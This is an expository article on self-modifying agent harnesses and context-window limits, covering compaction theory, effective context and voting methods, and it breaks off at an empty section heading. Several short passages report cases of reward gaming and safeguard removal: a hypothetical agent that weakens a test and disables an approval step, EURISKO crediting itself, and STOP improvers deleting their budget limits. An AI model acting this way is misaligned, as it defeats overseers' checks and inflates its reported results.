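# Self-improving agent harnesses and fixed context limits

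## Agent harnesses and the limits of the context window

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. The ordinary software that runs around the model is the agent's harness. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so the harness has to turn a long task into a series of inputs that each fit within that limit. At first people wrote every harness by hand. Some agents now edit their own harnesses by adding notes, changing their instructions or rewriting code based on earlier runs, while the underlying model stays the same. Whether an agent can get past its model's reading limit in this way depends a good deal on what "the limit" means and what counts as getting past it.

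### From one call to an agent

Every use of a language model consists of one or more separate calls. In each call, a program sends the model some text and the model writes a continuation. The call does not change the model, so for the next call to take account of the last one, the program has to send the earlier text again.

Models process text as tokens, which are often parts of words. The context window is the largest number of tokens a model can take into account in one call. *Context windows*, a page in Anthropic's developer documentation for the Claude models, compares it to working memory, as distinct from the huge body of text used in training. The total includes the user's question, standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, the conversation so far, every tool result, images, documents, and the model's answer, along with any reasoning it writes before answering. Anthropic's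 servers reject a request if the input alone is too long, and if the model reaches the limit partway through an answer, the answer stops there.

The leading commercial models now have context windows of about a million tokens. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists Claude Fable 5.2 with a window of 1 million tokens and a maximum output of 128,000. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, has a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which up to 922,000 can be input and 128,000 output, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra* in the software directory TrustList. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives the same three figures for the preceding model. Google's Gemini 4 Neon has a window of 1 million tokens, according to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Neon*, which takes the figure from Google's developer pages.

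Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a full window of one million tokens holds roughly 2,500 pages. Few people would ask a question that long, but agents fill the window in a different way.

Suppose a user asks an agent to repair a program that fails one of its tests. The first call to the model contains the instructions, the tool descriptions and the request. The model cannot run anything itself, so it outputs a request to run the test. The harness runs the test, adds the error message to the history and calls the model again with the full history. The model then outputs a request for a file, and the harness appends the file to the history and calls the model a third time with the longer history. This cycle, called the agent loop, continues until the model stops requesting tools or the harness ends the run.

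If each step adds 5,000 tokens to the history, a million-token window is full after about 200 steps. Because each call resends the whole history, the model will by then have processed about 100 million tokens. At the price of $8 per million input tokens given in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, that would cost about $800. Caching, which lets the provider reuse work on text it has already processed, cuts the price of the repeated part to $0.20 per million, or about $20 for the run. But cached tokens still take up space in the window like any others, as Anthropic points out.

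Two hundred steps is a short run for a current agent. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as able to work on ambiguous engineering problems for days, and it had already described an earlier model, Fable 5, as staying focused over millions of tokens in long tasks. Runs of that length involve more text than fits in a single call, so something has to choose what the model receives at each step.

### What the harness does

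*Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) defines the harness as the software and configuration that govern a model's execution in a task environment. It divides the harness's work into seven functions, which a real system may combine in the same module. Each function affects the context window.

| Function | What it covers | How it bears on the window |
|---|---|---|
| Agent loop and execution control | Model and tool calls; continuing, stopping, cancelling, recovering from errors | Sets how many calls a task gets |
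| Tool and skill orchestration | Making tools and stored procedures available, and carrying out the model's requests | Tool descriptions and loaded procedures use up tokens |
| Context construction | Assembling the text for each call | Selects what the model receives |
| Memory and state management | Keeping information between calls or sessions | Holds material outside the window until a call needs it |
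| Context compaction | Summarising the history, pruning tool outputs | Keeps the input under the limit |
| Scheduling and coordination | Dividing up work, including among subagents (separate model sessions) | Gives each part of the task a window of its own |
| Execution infrastructure | Isolation of risky actions, permissions, storage, logs | Preserves records that later calls can consult |

Shah and Kathrotia (2026), in *Harnesses That Improve Themselves*, instead divide the harness into four components: context and state, agent control, the interface for actions, and verification and recovery. The list of seven has no separate row for verification and recovery, which covers checks such as running a test suite before the agent stops. Wei and colleagues count an agent's internal checks as part of the harness but place the final assessment outside it, where the agent cannot alter it.

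In their notation, a model M with harness H in environment E produces a record of the run, τ, and a separate assessment J turns that record into a score:

τ ~ Run(M, H, E),  y = J(τ)

M includes the learned weights and, for present purposes, the size of the window, which depends on the model and the service that provides it. An agent that edits H can therefore change which tokens go into a call, how many calls there are and what happens to the results, but it can't make a single call accept more tokens than the window allows. It could only escape the limit by arranging many calls that each stay within it.

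Shah and Kathrotia review controlled evaluations in which the same model ran in different commercial harnesses. Its typical failures varied with the design of the harness rather than with the model family. These failures include overflowing the context window, repeating a command that has already failed, and stopping without testing the work. The number of tokens used per solved task can also vary tenfold between harnesses. Some apparent limits of the model are therefore faults in the harness that a better harness can fix, whoever writes it.

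A model may not have a count of the room left in its context window. For some Claude models, including Sonnet 5, Anthropic inserts the total allowance at the start of each request and an updated count after each tool call, so the model can plan around the remaining space. Newer models such as Fable 5 do not get these automatic notices, though developers can set an explicit budget for a task.

### The effective context

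A model may do badly with an input even when it fits inside the context window. Researchers usually find that performance falls as the input gets longer, an effect called context rot. The effective context is the input length up to which a model still does a given task well, and it is often shorter than the window.

The definition doesn't specify the task or what "well" means. For a given task and pass mark, the effective context is the greatest length up to which the score stays above that mark. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) examined the hypothesis that this length depends on the task, expecting more complex tasks to break down at shorter lengths. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a window of 272,000 tokens, on three tasks with inputs from about 8,000 to about a million tokens.

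In the easiest task, a "needle in a haystack" test, the model has to find one phrase or number buried in unrelated text. GPT-5 still did well on this as the text grew. In the second task, OOLONG, the input is a long list of questions. The model has to categorize each one and then add up the results, so nearly every line affects the answer. The third, OOLONG-Pairs, uses the same kind of list, but the answer depends on nearly every pair of entries. GPT-5's performance dropped on both OOLONG tasks as the input grew, and it dropped sooner on OOLONG-Pairs.

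On OOLONG at 131,000 tokens, less than half its context window, GPT-5 scored 44.0 out of 100. On OOLONG-Pairs at 32,000 tokens, about an eighth of the window, it scored 0.1. Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open model, scored 36.0 and 0.1 on the same two tests. These inputs all fit well within GPT-5's window, so a bigger window would not have helped it.

The pairs test has only 20 queries and is scored differently from OOLONG, so 44.0 and 0.1 are not directly comparable. A low score at a single length could also mean that the task is hard at any length, so showing rot requires a drop in score on the same task as inputs get longer.

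GPT-5 is also a 2025 model, so its results are dated. GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's strongest model, accepts more than three times as much input and may well do far better on both tests. Anthropic still warns, in documentation that covers its 2026 models, that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count grows, but it gives no figures. It advises developers to be as careful about what goes into the context as about how much space there is. Anthropic also describes Fable 5 as staying focused over millions of tokens, which suggests less degradation, but this description does not compare short and long inputs on the same task. It is therefore hard to quantify the effective context of the newest models or determine how it varies by task. There is good evidence that context rot was severe in 2025, but less certainty about how severe it is at the end of 2026.

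### Why length alone is a poor measure

The three tasks differ in how the necessary work grows with the input. Take a list of n entries.

Finding one fact in a list requires a constant amount of relevant information, however long the list is, and the model can ignore the rest once it has found the fact. Labelling every entry in a list of n entries takes n judgements, so the work is proportional to the length. Comparing every entry with every other takes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which grows roughly with the square of the length. Doubling a list from 1,000 to 2,000 entries therefore doubles the number of labels but roughly quadruples the number of pairs, from 499,500 to 1,999,000.

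At 30 tokens an entry, 1,000 entries take up 30,000 tokens, or 3% of Fable 5.2's context window. But a single answer from Fable 5.2 can be at most 128,000 tokens long, including reasoning, so the model could not write even one token for each of the 499,500 pairs of entries. It would need to use a shortcut, such as sorting the entries into groups and working out the pairs from the groups, or have a program make the comparisons. About 33,000 entries would fill the window, and they would form some 544 million pairs.

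A claim that a model "handles a million tokens" means little unless the task is specified. Needle tests are the natural way to advertise a long context window, and they are also the most forgiving. Zhang and colleagues note that by 2025 the best models could reliably solve them at a million tokens or more, but struggled on OOLONG at far shorter lengths.

A task's growth rate gives a good idea of how quickly performance worsens with length, but it does not determine how hard the task is to begin with. The same experiments included BrowseComp-Plus, which gives the model 1,000 documents and a question whose answer depends on several of them. The number of relevant documents stays constant, as with the needle, but the test is harder than a plain search because the model has to find each document and connect them. Answering a question about a code repository is also nominally a constant task when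 the answer depends on a fixed number of files, but it is demanding in practice.

The growth rate also affects what a harness can discard or split. In a constant task, the harness can discard nearly everything, provided it keeps the right piece. In a linear task, every line contributes, so discarding any of them hurts the result, but the harness can split the list and label each part in a separate call. Splitting works less well when the task involves pairs. If the harness cuts the list into ten parts, most pairs have their two entries in different parts, so no call that reads only one part includes both.

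### Three tests of escape

"Escaping the context limit" can mean at least three things, and it helps to test for them separately.

The first test is length, or whether the agent can handle more than fits in the window. This test is easy to pass on its own. Some chat interfaces, including Anthropic's, can drop the oldest messages as new ones arrive, so a conversation can continue indefinitely even though its beginning is no longer in the model's context.

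One test of quality is whether the agent does as well on a long input as on a short one. The baseline should be the same system on the same kind of task at a length it handles comfortably, and it must score respectably there, since a system that fails at every length would otherwise pass. Comparing the agent with a bare model on the long input is a much less demanding test. Zhang and colleagues gave plain GPT-5 BrowseComp-Plus inputs of 6 to 11 million tokens, and it scored zero because the inputs did not fit in its context window. Any harness that produced some correct answers would look impressive by comparison.

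The final question is whether the gain comes from the agent's own changes. The baseline is the same model in the harness its engineers gave it. If the model handled the long input just as well in that harness, the agent's edits added nothing, even if the final score is high.

Running the original and self-edited harnesses with the same model, each on short inputs and on inputs longer than the window, would cover all three tests. The length test is whether the edited harness completes the long tasks at all. The quality test is the gap between its scores on short and long tasks, and the authorship test is how much it outscores the original harness on the long tasks.

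An agent can pass one of these tests and fail another. A recursive language model is a harness that keeps the input in a program variable and lets the model write code to call models on pieces of it. It might pass on length and quality but fail on authorship, because people designed it. An agent that rewrites its own instructions and then fixes more bugs in small programs has improved through its own changes, but if every task already fitted in the window, this is no evidence about length. An agent might also redesign its own memory and work through ten million tokens that its first harness could not handle, but fail on quality because it misses details it would have caught in ten pages.

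## What counts as an agent modifying its own harness

Applying the authorship test requires knowing which changes to a harness are the agent's own. Harness self-modification occurs when an agent draws on its own experience to change its harness, and the change persists and affects later behaviour while the model's weights stay fixed. Almost every agent writes something to disk as it works, so the term would cover nearly all agents if changes didn't have to come from experience and persist.

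### A formal definition

Wei and colleagues give a precise version under the name "harness self-evolution". The process runs in rounds. In round k the agent works through a batch of n tasks with the harness it had at the end of the previous round, Hₖ₋₁. Each task produces a record τ, which includes any feedback. An update procedure takes the old harness and the batch of records, Bₖ, and produces the next harness:

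τᵢ ~ Run(M, Hₖ₋₁, Eᵢ) for i = 1, …, n

Hₖ = Update(Hₖ₋₁, Bₖ)

Every round uses the same model M. The update step covers diagnosing failures, proposing changes and deciding which to keep. If no change passes, the old harness stays in place.

The formula comes with two requirements. First, the system must use feedback from its own runs to build or select revisions, and it must keep the mechanism for making more revisions. Second, it must store the revisions it accepts and load them in a later run. People may still provide feedback or approve each change. A single update that meets both requirements is enough to demonstrate the capability.

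This definition does not require the change to help. Wei and colleagues reserve "self-improvement" for a gain established by comparison. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) uses a very similar set-up but requires a gain for reliable adoption. An agent A should adopt a change c only if J(A with c) > J(A), where J is the expected reward over the tasks that users actually bring. Nobody can observe J directly, so the system has to estimate it from a sample of validation tasks.

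Self-modification is distinct from self-improvement, because an agent can also modify itself for the worse. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) describes a hypothetical agent that edits a test to accept incomplete output, gives a new tool write access, and then disables the approval step that governed the tool. All three edits could persist, and the first could raise the agent's measured score, but none of them makes the agent better at its work.

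### Changes that last for one run

Other papers use the terms more loosely. *Learning to Self-Evolve* (2026) notes that "self-evolution" has referred to many concepts, and separates methods that improve on a single problem from those that carry experience into new problems. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) includes the single-problem kind, such as an agent that criticises its first attempt and keeps the criticism in its context for the second. In *Live-SWE-agent* (2025), an agent starts with basic command-line tools and writes scripts to use as extra tools while it fixes one software issue.

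*Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) excludes temporary changes of this sort. It separates an agent's execution state, such as its current plan and working memory, from its durable prompts, memory, tools and control logic. The agent typically discards the execution state when a task ends. *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) has a broader scope in another respect, because its term "recursive self-improvement" also covers changes to model weights.

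The boundary between runs is somewhat arbitrary for very long tasks. Suppose an agent works on one task for three days, and on the first day it writes a script that indexes its own notes. The script may help it work through many context windows of text, which would be a gain from the agent's own change. But if the harness discards the script at the end, the agent starts the next task with the engineers' original harness and has to reinvent the index. Changes within a run are therefore evidence about whether an agent can escape the context limit on one task, but not about whether agents get better at escaping it over time.

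### What an agent can edit

Zhou and colleagues sort the editable parts of a harness into context, memory, skills and code. If memory policies and the update procedure are listed separately, the parts can be roughly ordered from the contents of the harness to the mechanism that changes it.

| Part | Example of a change | Possible effect on the use of the window |
|---|---|---|
| Stored notes | Saving a strategy that worked | A few useful lines replace a long history |
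| Instructions and skills | Rewriting a standing instruction, or storing a procedure with its scripts | The model searches or divides long material differently |
| Memory policies | Changing what a summary must keep, or when to retrieve a note | Different information survives when the history no longer fits |
| Tool and control code | Rewriting a file viewer or the agent loop | Tool outputs take up less space, or subagents take over parts of the task |
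| Update procedure | Changing how the agent diagnoses failures or tests its edits | None directly, but later edits to the other parts will differ |

Higher-level edits usually affect more of the agent's behaviour. A bad note does harm when the agent retrieves it, but a bad change to the agent loop can affect every task. Wei and colleagues point out that changes to shared context handling or scheduling can also alter the inputs of unedited components.

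### Who makes the edit

The model that suggests changes to a harness doesn't have to be the model that does the tasks. *Self-Harness* (2026) distinguishes between human engineers revising a harness by hand, a stronger outside agent improving a weaker one, and an agent improving the harness it runs in. Using an outside model is more common in recent research. Of the 17 systems that Shah and Kathrotia classify, 13 use an external coding optimizer and four use the same model for both roles.

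The classification isn't always clear. Shah and Kathrotia put the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that edits its own program, in the same-model group, but Zhou and colleagues label it "joint" because a separate diagnosis guides the agent's edits.

Wei and colleagues' definition allows an outside proposer if the system learns from its own runs. The authorship test is stricter. If a stronger model rewrites a weaker one's harness, the result shows that the weaker model had room to improve, but not that it could have found the improvement itself. Shah and Kathrotia conclude that same-model editing works when the task agent is already a capable coding model, but small models and agents in fields such as robotics still need an outside optimizer.

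### Hard cases

Many agents summarise their history when the context window is nearly full. If the threshold and summary instructions are fixed, this is not self-modification, because the harness doesn't change. Wei and colleagues explicitly exclude it, along with appending to a log. An agent would be modifying its harness if it found that its summaries kept losing file names it later needed, and rewrote the summary instructions to preserve them. ACON, a system in Zhou and colleagues' survey, automates this kind of revision. It compares runs that succeeded with the full history to runs that failed with a compressed one, then revises its compression guidelines.

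Saving a user's preference to a file is a borderline case. If a user asks for British spelling and the agent saves a note that the harness loads in every later session, the agent has made a persistent change in response to feedback. This arguably counts as modifying its harness, though it doesn't help with long inputs. If no later session reads the file, it doesn't count.

A tool that an agent writes during a task counts as a change to its harness once the agent keeps it and a later task loads it. Wei and colleagues describe a demonstration in which Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote tools for looking up and summarising data across a company's spreadsheets. On the first task, the number of tool calls fell from 13 to 3, but the agent used 15.7% more tokens and took 54.9% longer. Savings began with the second task, when the agent reused the tools, and reached about 110,000 tokens after five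 tasks, which illustrates why persistence matters. The exact savings are uncertain because this was one demonstration and its two sets of figures are inconsistent about the resources used on the first task.

If an engineer trains a model to write better summaries, the model changes but the harness doesn't, so this is not harness self-modification. *Learning to Self-Evolve* uses reinforcement learning to make a model better at self-editing. That training also falls outside the definition, but harness edits that the trained model makes afterwards can fall within it. The authorship test should then use the trained model in both harnesses, so that the benefit of training isn't counted as a benefit of editing.

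An outside optimizer might search through many harnesses and export the best one. Wei and colleagues would count the exported program only if it keeps an update mechanism after deployment. Even then, only the changes the agent made after deployment would count as its own.

### Earlier self-modifying programs

The idea is much older than language models. Douglas Lenat, in *EURISKO* (1983), described a program that used heuristics, or rules of thumb, to discover concepts in fields such as circuit design. Lenat's previous program explored mathematics with a fixed set of heuristics. As it moved into areas they did not suit, the share of good discoveries fell from 62.5% to below 10%, according to George Johnson's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984). EURISKO stored heuristics in the same format as other concepts, so its heuristics could also modify heuristics. In one case, it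 loosened a heuristic by replacing an "and" in the conditions with an "or". The new version was no more useful, so EURISKO deleted it and wrote a rule against making that replacement.

EURISKO designed the fleets that won a national war-game tournament in 1981 and again, under changed rules, in 1982. Lenat checked its results each morning, encouraging promising ideas and removing mistakes, and he gave the program only 40% of the credit for the win. EURISKO's attempts to modify its own control code "always resulted in bugs". One new heuristic reached almost the highest rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another heuristic found something valuable. Because heuristics could edit any safeguard in the code, Lenat eventually added a small layer that they could not change.

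In *Gödel Machines*, Jürgen Schmidhuber (2003) proposed a much stricter condition for accepting a change. A Gödel Machine can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after it proves that making the rewrite now has higher expected utility than leaving the code alone and continuing to look for a better rewrite. It must therefore ignore any improvement it cannot prove useful with its axioms, time and memory. Nobody has axioms that predict how a language model will respond to a reworded instruction, so current systems rely on tests.

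An early version with a language model came from Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*. They started with a short program, the improver, which asks a model for several better versions of some code and returns the one with the highest score. They then had the improver work on its own code:

Iₜ = Iₜ₋₁(û, Iₜ₋₁, L)

Here Iₜ is the improver after t rounds, L is the unchanged language model, and û is the average quality of the solutions an improver produces on a set of tasks. The experiment is at the top of the ladder because the agent edits the update procedure itself.

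With GPT-4, the average score on new instances of a puzzle about hidden patterns in bit strings rose over the first three rounds, but it fell with the weaker models GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Zelikman and colleagues also tried one of the better improvers on five other tasks without further changes. It beat the original improver on all five. The smallest gain was on an assignment problem, where the score rose from 20.6% to 22.1%, and the largest was on a logic problem, where it rose from 21.2% to 75.1%. These were small puzzles, so the results are weak evidence about long inputs, but they suggest that self-editing needs a sufficiently capable model.

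Zelikman and colleagues had the same problem with safeguards as Lenat. They wrote budget limits into the improver's own prompt, but later versions of the improver removed them, so the researchers had to put the limits in the scoring function instead.

### The argument for escape

The case that agents can get past the context limit by modifying their own harnesses rests on five premises:

1. External state, such as files and program variables, can stand in for a longer window.
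2. Models can use that state well on real tasks.
3. Agents can improve how they use it by their own changes to the harness.
4. The changes they keep are real and general gains.
5. The gains hold in long unattended use.

If the first premise is false, it doesn't matter who writes the harness, because no arrangement of short calls would be enough. Only a longer window or a different model would help. The premise could also hold for some tasks, such as finding one fact, but not for others, such as comparing every pair of entries.

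The second premise could fail even if the first holds. A model might have everything it needs in files but not open them, or search them for the wrong thing. How much this weakens the rest of the argument depends on the cause. If the harness makes the files hard to use, the agent can fix that, and self-modification may be especially valuable. But if the model uses external state badly in every harness, no edit will help and the model needs further training.

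Without the third premise, agents might still work well far beyond their context windows, but only in harnesses that people or other models had designed for them. Many users wouldn't mind, but an agent facing an unfamiliar kind of long task would have to wait for someone else to adapt its memory to it.

If the fourth premise fails, the agent has learned the peculiarities of its practice tasks, or loopholes in the test. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment in which unrestricted self-editing gave the highest score on the development tasks but almost no gain on other benchmarks. It also more than doubled the tokens used per task. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) argues that automatic harness evolution already exists, and that the harder problem is to improve without overfitting, hiding failures or getting worse at rare but important tasks. On that view, the fourth premise is more doubtful than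 the third.

The fifth premise is about how changes accumulate. Each accepted edit shapes the runs that the agent learns from next, so an early mistake can lead to others, and there may be no one like Lenat to remove it. If this premise fails but the others hold, agents could still get past the limit with someone reviewing their edits. They would count as self-modifying under Wei and colleagues' definition, which permits human approval, but their owners could not safely let them run alone.

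## What memory outside the window can and cannot replace

The argument that agents can escape a fixed context limit assumes that external state can replace a longer window. In theory, it largely can. A machine that reads one symbol at a time can carry out any computation if it has a large enough store that it can rewrite. But this result assumes unlimited time and no errors, and it doesn't apply to agents that keep only a summary of what they have read.

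### A small view and a large store

In the 1930s Alan Turing described a machine that works on a long tape divided into cells, with one symbol in each. The machine is in one of a fixed number of states. At each step it reads the symbol in the current cell, and a table determines from that symbol and the machine's state what it writes, whether it moves left or right, and which state it enters next. Computer scientists generally accept that such machines can carry out any procedure a computer can. Some, called universal machines, can simulate all the others.

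A language model with a fixed window resembles the table because it has a huge but finite number of possible inputs and, with randomness turned off, gives one output for each. On its own, such a model has a fixed amount of memory however long the task is. In *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, Schuurmans (2023) connected Google's Flan-U-PaLM 540B to a store of named values. At each step, a simple program fetched a prompt from the store, sent it to the model, and used pattern matching to copy values from the answer back into the store. One of those values determined the next prompt.

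Schuurmans then wrote prompts that imitate a universal machine with 15 states and two symbols. One state ignores the symbol it reads, so only 29 cases can arise. The model answered all 29 correctly without retraining, which proves it would follow the machine through a run of any length.

In the first result, the program around the model did some of the computation. A follow-up, *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024), describes this need for outside pattern matching as a weakness and avoids it. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, prove a similar theorem for agents with a planning model and a working model. But their planner takes the whole memory as input at every step, so the proof applies less to a fixed window.

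The type of store greatly affects what a system can compute. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, compare harnesses built around the same fixed model. If the harness only replaces old text with a summary, the system has no more computational power than a machine with a constant amount of memory. For example, it cannot check whether two arbitrarily long strings are identical. A system whose harness lets the model read and write an outside memory has the full power of a Turing machine.

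This universality is easy to obtain and leaves out most of what a user cares about. Cui and colleagues point out that a harness that can run Python programs is universal whatever model it contains. Nearly every coding agent can run Python programs, including those that perform poorly.

One omission is the number of model calls a computation takes. To compare two adjacent 1,000-character strings, a simple Turing machine moves back and forth between them once per character, which takes about two million steps. With one model call per step, the comparison takes about two million calls, though an ordinary program can do it in one line of code.

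The proof also depends on the model perfectly executing prompts that a person wrote. Schuurmans reports that some other models failed, and that even the successful one could not reliably follow "if-then-else" instructions. Newer models are much better at this, but an agent doing real work constantly encounters prompts that nobody has checked. The agent must also find the right program itself, which the theorem does not guarantee because it shows only that a suitable sequence of calls exists.

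### How much a summary can hold

Suppose an agent reads a million independent yes-or-no facts, such as whether each customer has paid, and keeps only a 2,000-token summary. Each fact takes one bit to record, so the list contains a million bits. If the model's vocabulary has about 131,000 (2¹⁷) tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits, so the summary can hold at most 34,000 bits, or 3.4% of the list.

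Many different lists must therefore share the same summary. As *KVMem* (2026) points out, a model that has only the summary cannot tell which of two histories produced it, even if a later question depends on the difference.

The summary could record 34,000 facts exactly and drop the others, or it could encode all of them roughly. *What to Keep, What to Forget* (2026) analyses compaction with rate–distortion theory, which relates the number of bits available to the error they make unavoidable. For independent facts that are equally likely to be true or false, the standard formula is

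r ≥ 1 − H(e), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e)

Here r is the number of bits per fact and e is the share of wrong answers. With r = 0.034, e is about 39% even with the best possible encoding, compared with 50% for guessing.

Real documents are usually easier to summarize because their facts are related. If every customer in France has paid, one sentence covers them all. An agent that knows the question in advance may need to keep only one number. The difficulty comes from later questions it can't predict.

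In *Context Compaction Theory*, Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this limit. They treat a summary as a single message from one person, who has seen the data, to another, who will receive the question later. The smallest summary that keeps errors below a given rate is the same size as the shortest message that does so. A better model can't lower this minimum, because it can't recover information that the summary leaves out.

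Existing methods can also fall well short of the theoretical limit. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a list of 15,000 web addresses, about 500,000 tokens long, and had Anthropic's compaction service summarise it. They specified in the instructions that the only later questions would be whether a given address was on the list. Half of the 200 test addresses were on the list, so guessing would give an error rate of 50%. The error rates in three runs were 50.5%, 53.5% and 55.5%, compared with 2% when the full list was in the window.

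The summaries contained about 14,000 bits each and mostly described the kinds of address on the list. A Bloom filter of the same size, a standard data structure for checking whether an item is on a list, would have been wrong about a third of the time. This result comes from one service on one artificial task, and a different prompt might have produced a longer or better summary. But it shows that a capable model may not produce a good encoding even when told what the questions will be like.

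The evidence on ordinary prose is more mixed. In *Evaluating Context Compaction on the Questions That Come Later*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reduced short passages to a quarter of their length by keeping the sentences a model judged necessary for one question. This improved accuracy on that question by 11.4 percentage points over deleting sentences at random, but made no detectable difference on other questions about the same passage. Deleting the least informative words, regardless of the question, did 12.5 points better than random deletion on those other questions. But on records of agents using tools, where later steps needed exact identifiers, keeping whole sentences worked better than random deletion, and the word-based method showed no detectable gain.

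An agent can avoid this loss by keeping the original list in a file. A short program can then look up any customer at almost no cost. Questions that need judgement, such as which customers sound likely to leave, may require the model to reread much of the source. Tirmazi and colleagues estimate that condensing an 800,000-token history into a new 100,000-token summary would cost $13 per question with Claude Fable 5. Writing the summary alone would take about 26 minutes. The agent also has to realise that its summary is missing something, which may not be apparent if the summary reads smoothly.

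### How many turns fit

Even if the input is in a file, the agent's own history still takes up space in the window. Consider a root session, the main session that directs the work. Suppose each turn adds 2,000 tokens, including the code the model writes and a shortened version of the result. With a 272,000-token window, the session has at most

272,000 / 2,000 = 136 turns

and slightly fewer once the instructions take up some space. A million-token window would allow 500.

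The session can still process a lot of text, because one turn can run a program that starts many other model calls. If each turn started 1,000 calls that each read 100,000 tokens, 136 turns would cover 13.6 billion tokens. The turn limit matters more for work that is hard to parallelize, such as debugging, where the result of one attempt determines the next.

Zhang and colleagues note that the limit on the root session's length isn't fundamental either, since a harness could move that session's history into a variable as well. The session could then continue indefinitely, but each turn's context would contain only part of its history. If the model failed to retrieve the record of an unsuccessful repair, it might try the same repair again.

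### How errors add up

Longer runs also provide more opportunities for mistakes. If a task has s steps, each step succeeds independently with probability p, and any mistake ruins the result, the chance of success is pˢ. At 99.9% reliability per step, a 1,000-step task succeeds about 37% of the time, and a 10,000-step task about 0.005% of the time. A 90% chance of completing 1,000 steps requires about 99.99% reliability per step.

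Dividing a task into separate calls can make each step more reliable, but it also adds steps that could fail. Qiao and colleagues tested both effects on arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operations. They compared a single call that evaluated the whole expression with an agent that chose one operation at a time, calculated it in a separate call, and wrote the result back to memory. At 30 operations, the agent was 18 to 35 percentage points more accurate, depending on which of three open models it used. On short expressions, it sometimes did no better or did worse, because every extra call could introduce an error.

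The formula underestimates the chance of success on many real tasks, because an agent can notice and fix mistakes. Suppose a check catches 99% of wrong steps and the agent then redoes them correctly. The error rate falls from one in 1,000 to one in 100,000, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps rises from 37% to 99%. A coding agent can often check its steps by running tests. Where no test exists, it can ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers.

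### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes MAKER, a system that takes this second approach to an extreme. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, with a third peg as a spare. The player can move only one disk at a time and can't put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for 20 disks takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575.

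MAKER uses separate model calls for each move. The prompt contains a strategy for the whole puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move, but no earlier history. The model returns the next move and the resulting position, which the harness passes to the next step. The harness asks for each move repeatedly until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. It discards answers that are too long or in the wrong format, because these often come from confused reasoning.

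If a single answer is correct with probability p, and all wrong answers agree with one another (the worst case), the chance that voting selects the correct move is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

If each vote is correct with probability p = 0.999 and a move needs a lead of k = 3 votes to be chosen, voting picks a wrong move about once in a billion steps, and the chance of solving the whole puzzle is about 99.9%. Without voting, that chance is practically zero. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a much longer task doesn't need many more votes per step.

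Meyerson and colleagues ran the 20-disk puzzle with GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, and required a three-vote lead for each move. Every move was correct. Most steps needed only a few votes, though one took 18 rounds.

The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. Meyerson and colleagues supplied the strategy, so the model never had to plan. A description of the disks' position is short and contains everything the next move depends on. Each step has one right answer under that strategy, so a program can compare votes exactly. The model's errors were also rare and mostly unrelated. In two runs on the same 10,000 sampled steps, it got no step wrong both times. The researchers acknowledge that a short conventional program could also solve the puzzle, but they wanted to test whether a model could follow instructions for that long. They leave open whether important real problems divide into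 steps this neatly.

Voting lowers accuracy when the model usually gets a step wrong. With p = 0.4 and k = 3, the formula gives only a 23% chance of choosing the right answer. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) reports steps like this in Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of pieces swap places. OpenAI's o4-mini made few mistakes on most moves but got certain moves wrong more than half the time. Working one move at a time, it failed with more than 11 pieces on each side, although 12 pieces need only 168 moves. To help with the difficult steps, the paper's method has the model plan eight moves ahead, and the harness combines votes from overlapping plans. This let o4-mini solve the puzzle with 13 pieces on each side.

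### What stays fixed

However a harness arranges its calls, every decision still depends on at most one window of text, together with whatever the model learned in training. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, express this as

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ ∥ g(Π(xₜ))

where xₜ is the full record after t steps, Π selects the part the model can see, g is the model's choice of the next token, and ∥ means that the token joins the end of the record. Retrieval, compaction and recursive calls are different choices of Π. If two records have the same visible part, the model treats them identically, whatever else they contain. An agent that edits its harness can change Π but not g.

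Models sometimes do better when they see less of the record. Yang and colleagues trained some models to solve each subproblem in a separate context and others to read the full record. The models that used separate contexts stayed accurate on much longer problems than those in training, while the models that read the full record failed on problems only slightly longer because they had learned to rely on irrelevant patterns in the surrounding text.

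The first premise is therefore sound for storage and for tasks that divide into known steps. It is weaker when nobody knows in advance which pieces of text belong together. Suppose a company has five million tokens of contracts in 50 files of equal length, and a definition in one file changes the meaning of a clause in another. A model that reads each file separately may leave both passages out of its notes because neither looks important on its own. Reading every pair of files together would reveal the connection if the model recognised it, but that takes 1,225 calls and 245 million tokens of input. If the connection involved three files, there would be 19,600 combinations to read.

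## How current agents work past the context window

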